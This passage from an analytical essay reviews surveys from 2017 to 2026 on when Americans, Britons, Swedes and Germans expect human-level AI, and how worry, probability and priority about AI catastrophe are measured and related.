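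Forecasts that Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues collected in May 2024 suggest that a survey's method affects the answers more than the year it was run. Their American respondents gave a median of 2050 for the year by which AI would be 50% likely to have subjective experience, which was 26 years away. Twelve months earlier, AIMS respondents had expected something very similar in five years. Americans are unlikely to have pushed back their forecasts by two decades in one year, and the later survey used a different method, asking for several probabilities instead of one guess.

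The Sentience Institute ran AIMS again in 2025, with another supplement. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions the new wave but gives no expected dates from it. If the supplement repeated the 2023 questions about AGI and human-level AI, its results would allow the first direct comparison of expected dates over time.

### Dates given in 2025 and 2026

In a US poll from autumn 2025, about half the public expected something close to AGI almost immediately. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The poll defined "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that can pursue complex goals and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish, diagnosing patients, drafting contracts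 and learning new skills unaided. It defined "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Respondents could choose a period from "1-2 years" to "more than 20 years", or answer "already exists", "never" or "not sure".

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey in which 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. If these are shares of all respondents, and more than 2% answered "not sure" about expert-level AI, a majority of those with an opinion expected it by the autumn of 2027.

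The descriptions may have encouraged early answers. Respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were actively working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the current pace of AI development and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, so it had an interest in presenting the technology as close. However, Bryson Gillette notes that few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, so they did not simply repeat what they had read.

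Three quarters of these Americans thought people would develop expert-level AI, with or without strong safeguards, and 15% thought something would prevent it. In the Swedish survey a year earlier, nearly the same share had said AI would never do all jobs as well as humans. The countries may differ, but the questions also differed, since the American list contained only mental work while the Swedish question covered robots and every type of job.

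Members of the public seemed to expect much slower progress in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes AI experts, superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public members are especially engaged participants from earlier research, and the institute reweights the public's answers to match the US population. In the wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, all three groups made forecasts about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models software tasks, records how long the same tasks take a skilled human, and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey began, that length was an hour and a half for the best model.

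| Forecast (median) | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks done with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year when AI does eight-hour tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

The three groups nearly agreed about 2026 but differed by up to nine years about the longer tasks. The public's two medians are hard to reconcile. Going from an hour and a half in April to three hours in December would mean one doubling in about eight months. Going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, but the public expected that to take more than ten years, or over seven years per doubling. The experts' medians also imply a slowdown, but only to about three years per doubling. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached three hours and six minutes and so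 met the public's year-end forecast more than seven months early.

A typical member of this group could hardly expect AGI before 2037, since AGI would have to manage a day's programming and much else. Yet seven months earlier, half the respondents in the Future of Life Institute's poll expected expert-level AI by 2027, and the description they read included writing sophisticated software for critical infrastructure. The two samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain a ten-year gap. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. The LEAP question gave people a starting figure of an hour and a half and a target several times higher, while the Future of Life Institute's poll described brilliant machines under development at famous companies.

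LEAP also covered AGI, using a demanding definition. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. The institute's summary of the results gives no median for the public.

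These forecasts are of when the panel will agree that AGI exists, not when AGI will arrive. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects to a question of this type in an earlier wave, because even a perfect reasoner can give different probabilities to what a panel will say and what will happen. The LEAP team corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. For AGI, the wording probably makes the dates somewhat later, because a panel needs time to notice and agree.

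LEAP's most useful result for the second premise comes from a question the institute asked in the summer of 2025 and again in this wave. Panel members estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, but barely changed among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25.

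Over nine months of fast AI progress, the superforecasters' estimates moved more than five times as far as the public's. The question was about AI's impact, and someone can come to expect AGI sooner without expecting a more transformed world in 2040. The period also began too late to show the effect of ChatGPT's release in 2022. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the public's expectations closely follow the technology.

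### How far researchers and forecasters moved

Researchers and professional forecasters have changed their dates much more clearly than the public has. In 2016, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and in 2022 they gave the same chance by 2060. In the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2,778 researchers put the date at 2047. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that they also gave a 10% chance by 2027.

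The shift was larger on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, reports that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 50 years away in 2020. The Sentience Institute quotes a median forecast of August 2032 from December 2023. In February 2026 the median was 2033, two years later than in February 2025. If both sources used the same Metaculus question, as seems likely, the forecast date moved almost four decades earlier in about three years and has barely changed since.

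The American public's dates could not have moved that much, because they were already early. In the 2018 survey, the public's date was 35 years earlier than the researchers'. Five years later, the public's answer for human-level AI was 2028 and the researchers' was 2047, a gap of 19 years. The definitions still differed, but the gap narrowed mostly because the researchers' date moved earlier.

### Whether the public's date has moved

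The table below shows the middle answer from each survey on a common scale, with waits converted into calendar years, or calendar years into waits, where necessary. The date for the 2017 pilot comes from the straight-line estimate above.

| Survey | What people dated | Middle answer | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2017 pilot, US | Human-level AI | about 2030 | 13 years |
| GovAI, 2018, US | High-level machine intelligence | 2026 | 8 years |
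| Pauketat and colleagues, 2021, US | Sentient AI | 2031 | 10 years |
| Public First, 2023, US | Human-level AGI | 2023–2029 | 0–6 years |
| Public First, 2023, UK | Human-level AGI | 2030–2039 | 7–16 years |
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2023, US | Sentient AI | 2028 | 5 years |
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2023 supplement, US | Human-level AI | 2028 | 5 years |
| Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2024, US | AI with subjective experience | 2050 | 26 years |
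| Future of Life Institute, 2025, US | Expert-level AI | about 2027 | 2 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, US | Eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 11 years |

The date by which the US public expects human-level AI has hardly changed. In 2018, at least half of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely than not by 2028. In 2023, half of those who did not answer "never" expected human-level AI by the same year. In 2025, about half expected expert-level AI by 2027. The expected wait has shrunk from eight or ten years in 2018 to five in 2023 and two in 2025, mostly because time has passed.

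People may have changed their minds about AGI even if the date they give stays the same. Suppose a man held the median views of 2018, a 54% chance of AGI by 2028 and 70% by 2038, and reaches 2028 without seeing it. Of the 46 percentage points he had left for later years or never, 16 fell between 2028 and 2038. If he learned nothing else, he should now give AGI a 16/46, or about 35%, chance of arriving in the next ten years, down from the 54% he gave in 2018, and so expect a longer wait. Americans who in 2025 still thought AGI would arrive within two years must either have seen something that made them more confident, such as ChatGPT, or not have considered what they would have said in 2018. The second explanation is plausible because most of them probably made no forecast in 2018.

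Public First's polls give some support to the idea that ChatGPT changed when people expect AGI. In March 2023, 42% of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 35% said about as fast and 6% said slower. The British figures were 38%, 41% and 8%. People surprised by the speed of AI development would naturally expect AGI sooner too. But respondents were recalling their earlier expectations after several months of excited news coverage, and a person can be amazed by AI-generated pictures without changing when they expect AGI. Some respondents had no earlier expectation to revise, as 27% of the Americans had heard of AI only in the past year.

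However, the surveys' results differ from one another by more than any change over time they might reveal. Similar questions about sentient AI, asked within about twelve months of each other, gave expected waits of five years and 26 years. Two American samples in 2025 and 2026 put AI that can do a day's software work a decade later than fully expert-level AI. Differences of that size could easily hide a true shift of three or four years in the public's expected date, in either direction.

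Americans in 2026 therefore probably expect human-level AI in fewer years than Americans did in 2018, but there is no good evidence that ChatGPT changed the date by which they expect it. There is no earlier survey of the British or the Swedes to compare with. The simplest way to find out more would be to repeat Zhang and Dafoe's question word for word on a similar US sample.

The difference between an earlier expected date and a shorter wait matters for the rest of the argument. A woman who expected AGI in 2028 when asked in 2018, and still does, has a shorter wait but no new reason to think that she will live to see it or that there will be less time to prepare than she had supposed. On the rational reading, her estimate of the danger should stay about the same. Only the psychological reading, in which a harm weighs more as it gets closer, predicts that she will worry more.

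## What people mean when they say they are worried about AI

Researchers need a way to measure worry to find out whether expecting AGI sooner makes people worry more. Pollsters usually ask how "concerned" people are about AI, but respondents can interpret that word in several ways.

Worry is how much someone says a possible harm troubles her. It differs from judged probability, which is how likely she thinks the harm is. A nervous flyer may know that a crash is extremely unlikely and still dread the trip, while a smoker may accept that he will probably fall ill and rarely think about it. Worry also differs from priority, which is where someone ranks a problem among others, and from willingness to act, which is what she would do about it, such as signing a petition or changing her vote. The nervous flyer probably does not consider air safety the country's biggest problem and may never have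 written to a politician about it.

### Concern about extinction in 2023

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI and human extinction in the spring and summer of 2023. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2024) reports that 51.5% of respondents to that year's AIMS supplement were concerned about the possibility of AI ending the human race, and 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. A slightly earlier YouGov poll found similar results, with 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race and 44% saying this was very or somewhat likely.

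Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, doubted that these figures showed nearly half of Americans living in fear of extinction. They pointed out that people answering YouGov's question about concern might mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, that the thought makes them anxious, or some mixture of these. In April 2023 they therefore polled 2,444 US adults for the research organisation Rethink Priorities and asked about worry and probability separately.

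| Question to US adults in 2023 | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI might end the human race (YouGov) | Worry, probability and severity together | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Concern that AI might end the human race (Anthis and colleagues) | Worry, probability and severity together | 51.5% concerned |
| Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction (Anthis and colleagues) | Probability, with no time limit | 47.9% agree |
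| Chance of extinction from AI within 50 years (Elsey and Moss) | Probability | 22% say moderately likely or more |
| Chance of extinction from AI within 10 years (Elsey and Moss) | Probability | 9% say moderately likely or more |
| Worry in daily life about AI's negative effects on oneself and society (Elsey and Moss) | Worry | 28% a fair amount or more |
| The single most likely cause of human extinction (Elsey and Moss) | Probability compared with other threats | 4% choose AI |

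The question about daily worry covered every negative effect of AI, including lost jobs and fake videos, yet 72% of respondents said they worried only a little or not at all. The share who regularly worried about extinction was presumably well below 28%. So most people who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI ending the human race probably do not think about it much day to day.

People also gave lower probability estimates when the question had a time limit. Someone may think an event is likely to happen at some point but unlikely before 2033, so part of the gap between 47.9% and 9% is expected. The questionnaires may explain some of the rest. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and the Sentience Institute clearly framed its 2023 supplement around risk and safety, which may have made respondents more wary.

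The 4% figure leaves out people who considered AI dangerous but thought another cause more likely to end humanity. Respondents could choose only one cause, and 42% chose nuclear war. Someone who gave AI a 10% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war an 11% chance would have been among them. When another US survey by Rethink Priorities asked for a probability, the median respondent gave a 15% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, though the most common answer was around 1%.

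Pollsters have repeated some of these questions since. In the Pulse survey of about 5,600 US adults in early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that the share who worried little or not at all had fallen to 56%. In June 2026, the survey company Verasight found that 60% of Americans agreed with the statement "I feel anxious about the rise of AI". Some of the difference could be a real increase in worry, but Verasight offered only two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement. Someone who is slightly anxious about AI could "somewhat agree" with Verasight's statement and still tell Rethink Priorities that she worries "only a little bit".

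### Threats that come to mind unprompted

A list of threats can lead people to choose dangers they would never have thought of themselves. To avoid this, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. In results weighted to match the population, 58% mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. Only 9% mentioned AI, about the same share as mentioned natural disasters.

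In a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three threats from a list, about 17% chose AI or robots. A smaller share named AI in the later survey, which offered no list, even though people gave more answers. Most other threats were named more often in the later survey, probably because nearly everyone named three threats, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. Climate change, for instance, was at 38% in YouGov's poll and 58% in the later survey.

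Rethink Priorities offers two possible reasons why people might not mention extinction from AI unprompted. The idea may not occur to them, though they find it plausible once someone suggests it, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. If the idea doesn't occur to them, expecting AGI sooner cannot make them worry about extinction until something brings it to mind. If they are only embarrassed, they may already be worrying in private.

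Similar surveys suggest that the British are not unusual. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies and publicises such risks, asked people for the top three possible causes of extinction by 2100, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI. All these questions measure how readily AI comes to mind as a cause of extinction, not how probable people think it is. A respondent could list AI third and still give it a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction.

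### Priority and willingness to act

Questions about national priorities give even lower figures. The polling company Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. In September 2026, 1% named the advancement of computers and technology, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table. By contrast, 72.4% of the AIMS respondents that Anthis and colleagues describe agreed with a statement about the importance of AI safety. People can agree with such a statement without ranking AI safety above prices, immigration and everything else, as they would have to do to name AI in answer to Gallup's question. Gallup also asks only about today, so someone who expects an AI catastrophe in 2045 could reasonably answer "inflation" in 2026.

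In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, the campaign group behind *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI less as a problem of its own than as part of other problems, such as insecure work. People who rank AI low may therefore still worry about its effects.

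More people can support action on AI than worry about it. In the April 2023 poll by Elsey and Moss, 51% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it, but only 28% worried about AI at least a fair amount. People who worried more, or who thought extinction within 50 years more likely, tended to be more supportive. But women were more supportive of a pause than men and more doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. Many supporters may therefore have had reasons other than the arrival of AI more intelligent than people.

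Telling a pollster you support a pause takes no effort, so it is weak evidence of willingness to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find better evidence in October 2025 by testing 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (AI destroying humanity or escaping its control). In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, while those about existential risk did worst.

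This method forces people to choose, which stops them from rating every message highly. But it only ranks themes against each other, so the theme that comes first might not persuade people to act, and the one that comes last still might. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the theme that worried people most, but rarely saw losing one to AI as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

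### Harm to oneself, other Americans and future generations

Anthis and colleagues report that in the main 2023 AIMS survey, 58.7% of respondents agreed that AI "may be harmful to" them personally, 70.4% to people in the USA and 74.7% to future generations. These percentages exclude respondents who had no opinion.

More people saw a threat to future generations than to anyone alive now, but this does little to contradict the premise that nearer harms weigh more, because most of the gradient has nothing to do with time. The share rises by 11.7 percentage points from oneself to other Americans, and both could be harmed in the same year. It rises by only 4.3 points from living Americans to future generations.

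Logic partly explains the first increase. A US resident who thinks AI may harm her should also think it may harm people in the USA, whereas a retired teacher can expect AI to take other people's jobs but has no job of her own to lose. People also report more concern about society than about themselves. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking asked 403 US adults how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that 43% were more concerned about society and only 2.4% about themselves.

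The smaller increase, for future generations, may well be because people expect later generations to live with more powerful AI, and for longer. Future generations also include far more people, in every country, so there are more ways for at least some of them to come to harm. The AIMS answers do not distinguish between these explanations.

These results also can't show whether people care less about distant harms, because the questions asked whether AI may be harmful, not how much people worry about it. A father could agree that AI may harm his great-grandchildren without worrying about it, yet worry every night about a harm to himself that he thinks is much less likely. Even a question about worry would not be enough, because future generations are other people as well as later ones, and people might worry less about them for either reason.

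### Headlines about catastrophe and present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction from AI distract the public from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

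Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

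Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the third and largest experiment, they gave three ratings for each outcome: whether AI would cause it or be capable of causing it, how likely it was within the next ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They rated catastrophic risks well below immediate harms on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read, and rated the two about equal on impact.

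That last result is strange, because losing one's job to AI is surely less significant than the end of humanity. Respondents may have rated catastrophe lower because they doubted it would happen, even though the question told them to suppose it did. They may also have found it hard to rate outcomes of such different sizes on a ten-point scale. Whatever the reason, they did not separate severity from probability as fully as the questions required.

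Reading the catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings on a five-point scale were higher than the control group's by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase of 0.31 points was not statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

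If the critics were right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the change that they produced.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant, and it contradicts the critics' claim. The one fall, in rated impact, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Reading about extinction therefore does not seem to make people take present harms less seriously, at least within a single survey. Months of coverage of extinction might still affect what journalists and politicians pay attention to.

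Hoes and Gilardi compared present and future AI risks on capability, likelihood and impact, none of which measures worry. Their experiments therefore do not quite show that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks, as Gilardi says in a University of Zurich press release reproduced in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. People who think job losses are more likely than extinction will often worry about them more, but they can also worry more about extinction, despite thinking it less likely, because it would kill them.

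The ten-year limit also affects the comparison. Bias and misinformation from AI were already common in 2024, but a respondent who expected AGI in 2040 had good reason to rate a catastrophe before 2034 as unlikely. The same person might have rated it much more likely if they had expected AGI in 2030. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask when people expected AGI, so nobody can check whether those who expected it sooner rated catastrophe as more likely.

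Hoes and Gilardi's participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for research, as did those in Rethink Priorities' British survey. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the AIMS questions in late 2024 to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from panels that match the population more closely. The Prolific group saw AI as less of a threat, and differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not explain the gap. The general public may therefore rate catastrophe somewhat higher than Hoes and Gilardi's participants did. This problem affects the result about headlines less, because all four groups came from Prolific. However, Pauketat and colleagues warn that a message could persuade Prolific users more than it would other people.

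### Rankings of AI fears

The 403 participants in Clearer Thinking's study rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control and job loss. Superintelligence came 13th, and the possibility that AI might suffer came last.

Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, but its average rating was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned", as was the average for every other item except AI suffering. Many of the items in the middle of the list were too close together for their order to be reliable. People rated a more gradual loss of control higher, with the danger of handing more and more decisions to AI in seventh place. If that process became permanent, it would also be an AI catastrophe, though without a sudden takeover.

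People who were concerned about one problem tended to be concerned about the others. The average correlation between any two items was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in its Pulse survey, where Americans who agreed that AI poses severe dangers also tended to agree with statements about bias and privacy. The public does not seem to divide, as specialists sometimes do, into people who fear extinction and people who fear present harms. Answers to a question about superintelligence may in large part reflect a general unease about AI.

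Half of Clearer Thinking's participants read one sentence about each problem, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence involved a billion AI systems working in close coordination and ended with the possible destruction of all life on Earth. Across the 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Travis M. suggests that participants may already have had stable views, or may have been too concerned for more information to make much difference. It may also be easier to change what people think AI can do, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did, than how much they worry about it. But with about 200 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

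Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, published a much larger ranking in June 2026. It had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, marked those that personally concerned them and rated how worried they were about each. Job loss came first, with 64% at least "somewhat worried" about it, ahead of people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%).

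No other harm worried a majority, but each of the 20 worried at least a quarter of respondents. The share worried about AI "going rogue", the item closest to a loss of human control, was therefore between 25% and 50%. More respondents worried about crime, surveillance and terrorism, which all involve people misusing AI. Job loss ranked first in Anthropic's survey but fourth in Clearer Thinking's. One reason could be that Anthropic counted how many people were worried at all, while Clearer Thinking averaged how strongly they felt. A mild worry that nearly everyone shares would rank higher on Anthropic's measure.

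Anthropic's results also show that people worry about harms they have not experienced. Only about a fifth of those worried about dependence on AI said they would feel significant disruption if it became unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. This may be because heavy users like AI more and see less wrong with relying on it. Still, people can worry about a harm that is yet to happen, even if they expect it to affect mainly others.

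### The worry that the argument needs

To test the argument about AGI's date, researchers need to ask people how much they worry about a specific AI catastrophe, such as human extinction. Asking about "AI" in general is not enough, because general worry could rise entirely because of fears about jobs or fake videos.

Even a question about catastrophe will partly measure general unease about AI. Suppose that people who expect AGI soon worry more about extinction, but also worry more, by the same amount, about scams and low-quality AI images. The expected date of AGI would then be a poor explanation for their fear of extinction, since those other harms are already here. The evidence would be stronger if, among people equally worried about AI's present harms, those who expected AGI sooner worried more about catastrophe.

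When researchers ask how probable a catastrophe is, the period they specify can change the result. Suppose a man has always thought that AGI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives, but he now expects it in 2032 instead of 2040. In 2026, his estimate of the risk over the next ten years would rise from almost zero to about 5%, while his estimate for the rest of the century would stay at 5%. A poll that asked only about the next ten years would make it look as if he now thought AI was more dangerous, when he had only changed his mind about when AGI would arrive.

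The argument does not cover how high a priority people give AI or whether they are willing to act on their worry. Someone could lie awake over AI and still tell Gallup that the cost of living is the country's most important problem, so the fact that 1% name technology does not refute the argument. Growing support for AI regulation would not confirm it either, because that measures willingness to act.

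The 2023 AIMS supplement comes closer to meeting these requirements than the other surveys described here. The same respondents said whether they were concerned about AI ending the human race, whether they thought AI was likely to cause extinction, and when they expected AGI. But their answers about concern could still mean any of the things Elsey and Moss listed, and the question about extinction did not specify a time period.

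## Whether people who expect AGI sooner worry more

If the argument is right, people who expect AGI soon should on average worry more about an AI catastrophe than people who expect it late or never. Few surveys ask the same people about both, and those that do rarely report how the answers are related. The closest measured link is from Germany, where people who thought AI scenarios more likely to come true within ten years also saw AI as somewhat riskier. That link is weak, but this is roughly what one would expect even if the argument were true.

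### What consistent answers would look like

For someone who thinks that an AI catastrophe could come only from AGI, and soon after it, the earlier formula for lifetime risk also works for the next ten years:

chance of catastrophe within ten years = chance of AGI within ten years × chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

The table applies this to four invented people.

| | AGI within ten years | Catastrophe if AGI arrives | Catastrophe within ten years |
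|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Ben | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Carla | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| David | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Ben expects AGI sooner than Ana and sees almost twice as much danger. Carla agrees with Ana about the date but has a grimmer view of AGI, and she sees four times as much danger as Ana does. Even if Ana became certain that AGI would arrive within ten years, her estimate would only double, from 2.5% to 5%. Different opinions about what AGI would do can lead to much larger disagreements about the danger. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero.

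The expected date should therefore explain only a modest part of the differences in how much danger people see. If a quarter of the population agreed with each of the four people in the table, the correlation with the last column would be 0.42 for the first column and 0.87 for the second. If Ana and Ben thought that AGI had only a 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the first correlation would fall to 0.27, although all four people would still be reasoning perfectly.

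Real survey answers are also unreliable. With the reliabilities assumed in the earlier example (0.4 for dates and 0.7 for worry), a correlation of 0.42 would be measured as about 0.22, and one of 0.27 as about 0.14. The measured correlation would be lower still if worry followed perceived danger only loosely, as it does for the nervous flyer. A correlation of 0.2 between expecting AGI soon and worrying about catastrophe would therefore be consistent with the argument.

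For people who are sure that AGI will arrive eventually, the formula links an earlier arrival to greater danger only when the question asks about danger before a set date. Neither extinction question in the 2023 AIMS supplement set a date, so if these people worried more the sooner they expected AGI, the formula alone could not explain why.

### Whether people connect AGI with catastrophe

All this assumes that people see some real chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Someone who puts that chance at zero would have no reason to fear a catastrophe from AGI even if they expected AGI next week.

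*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offers some evidence on this from 1,100 German adults, whom the researchers recruited from an online pool in 2023. The questionnaire drew on 71 short statements about what AI will be or do in ten years, and each participant rated 15 of them. Participants judged how likely each statement was to come true, how risky and how useful it was, and whether they felt positively or negatively about it. The researchers converted the six-point scales to run from −100 to +100, so a score of zero is the middle of the scale and not a probability. These are the statements closest to AGI and catastrophe:

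| In ten years, AI … | Likely | Risky | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | +29.5 | +43.3 | +10.2 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | +57.2 | −23.8 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +17.6 | +49.0 | +4.8 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | +42.3 | −29.4 |
| Average of all 71 statements | +12.7 | +34.7 | −5.2 |

The German participants rated AI that surpasses people as both riskier and more useful than the average scenario. They thought AI was about as likely to escape human control as to become more intelligent than humans, but on average they did not expect it to destroy humanity. They therefore seem to have associated very capable AI more with a loss of control than with extinction.

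These averages cannot show that the same people expected both outcomes. Some participants may have expected that AI "is more intelligent than humans" and others that it "can no longer be controlled by humans". If the questionnaire assigned statements at random, only about 46 of the 1,100 participants would have rated both. No participant estimated how likely AI was to destroy humanity *if* it became more intelligent than people, which is the probability used in the formula.

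Participants also gave "destroys humanity" a lower risk score than "supervises our private life" (+67.1) or "makes political decisions" (+62.8), even though the end of humanity would be far worse. They may have rated it lower because they did not believe it would happen, as Hoes and Gilardi's respondents seem to have done when they rated the impact of catastrophes. Whatever the reason, a high risk score in this study does not necessarily mean a strong fear of catastrophe.

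American answers suggest that many people connect AGI with danger, though not very consistently. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that 62.9% of respondents to the 2023 AIMS supplement supported a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans. But 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, while 47.9% in the same survey agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. These last two figures total more than 100%, which suggests that some people agreed with both statements. They could have been thinking of criminals or generals using a controllable AI to kill everyone, but more probably some respondents agreed with whatever sounded reasonable as they read it.

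Premise 4 is therefore partly right. Many people think of danger when a survey mentions AI that surpasses humans, but they also think of benefits, and the danger they picture is often less severe than extinction. In the Swedish survey, most of the group that expected uncontrollable superintelligence also expected medical breakthroughs.

### The measured link in Germany

The German study also allows a rough test of the correlation itself. The researchers averaged each participant's ratings over the 15 statements and compared participants. People who thought the scenarios more likely to come true within ten years rated them as both riskier (a correlation of 0.21) and more useful (0.14). The two tendencies roughly cancelled out, and the likelihood ratings had no significant correlation with how positively or negatively people felt about the scenarios overall.

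A correlation of 0.21 means that differences in expected likelihood account for about 4.5% of the variation in perceived risk. The figure is close to the 0.22 in the invented example, but the German participants did not estimate when AGI would arrive. Each participant's average likelihood rating covered statements as varied as "AI is humorous" and "AI determines warfare", so it measures how much they expected of AI in general over ten years. Someone who expects a great deal from AI by 2033 will often expect AGI early too, but the study did not check this.

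The correlation may also understate the connection. People who saw AI as risky usually saw it as useless (the correlation was −0.64), but those who expected more from AI scored higher on both risk and usefulness. Among people who consider AI equally useful, the correlation between likelihood and risk is about 0.40, calculated from the three published correlations. This is nearly twice the original figure. The overall correlation is lower because some of the people who expected a lot from AI were keen on it and rated its risk low.

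There are two reasons to treat the higher figure with caution. Some people habitually tick the upper end of every scale, which would make ratings of likelihood, risk and usefulness rise together even if the beliefs were unconnected. Comparing people who gave the same usefulness rating can also exaggerate the link between high expectations and perceived risk, because someone who expects a lot from AI but rates it as only averagely useful may have lowered that rating because she thinks AI is risky.

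The researchers also averaged the ratings of each of the 71 statements and compared the statements. Participants did not rate the statements they found more likely as significantly riskier (the correlation was 0.15). The researchers concluded from this that "the felt distance of AI projections does not impact evaluations". But this compares scenarios, not people. Participants thought that criminals would very probably misuse AI and that AI would probably not administer justice, and they rated both as very risky. That is little evidence of whether someone who comes to expect an AI judge sooner would worry about it more.

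A sample of 71 statements is too small to rule out a modest link. The correlation of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to 0.37, so the data are compatible with no relationship and with one stronger than the researchers found when they compared people.

### Surveys that asked about both

The 2023 AIMS supplement is better suited to the question because it asked the same 1,099 Americans about both the date of AGI and extinction. Pauketat and colleagues report correlations among their measures of risk, threat, trust and moral concern, but do not report one between expected dates and concern about extinction. Anthis and colleagues' paper on the AIMS surveys gives the median dates and the share of people who were concerned, but does not relate the two.

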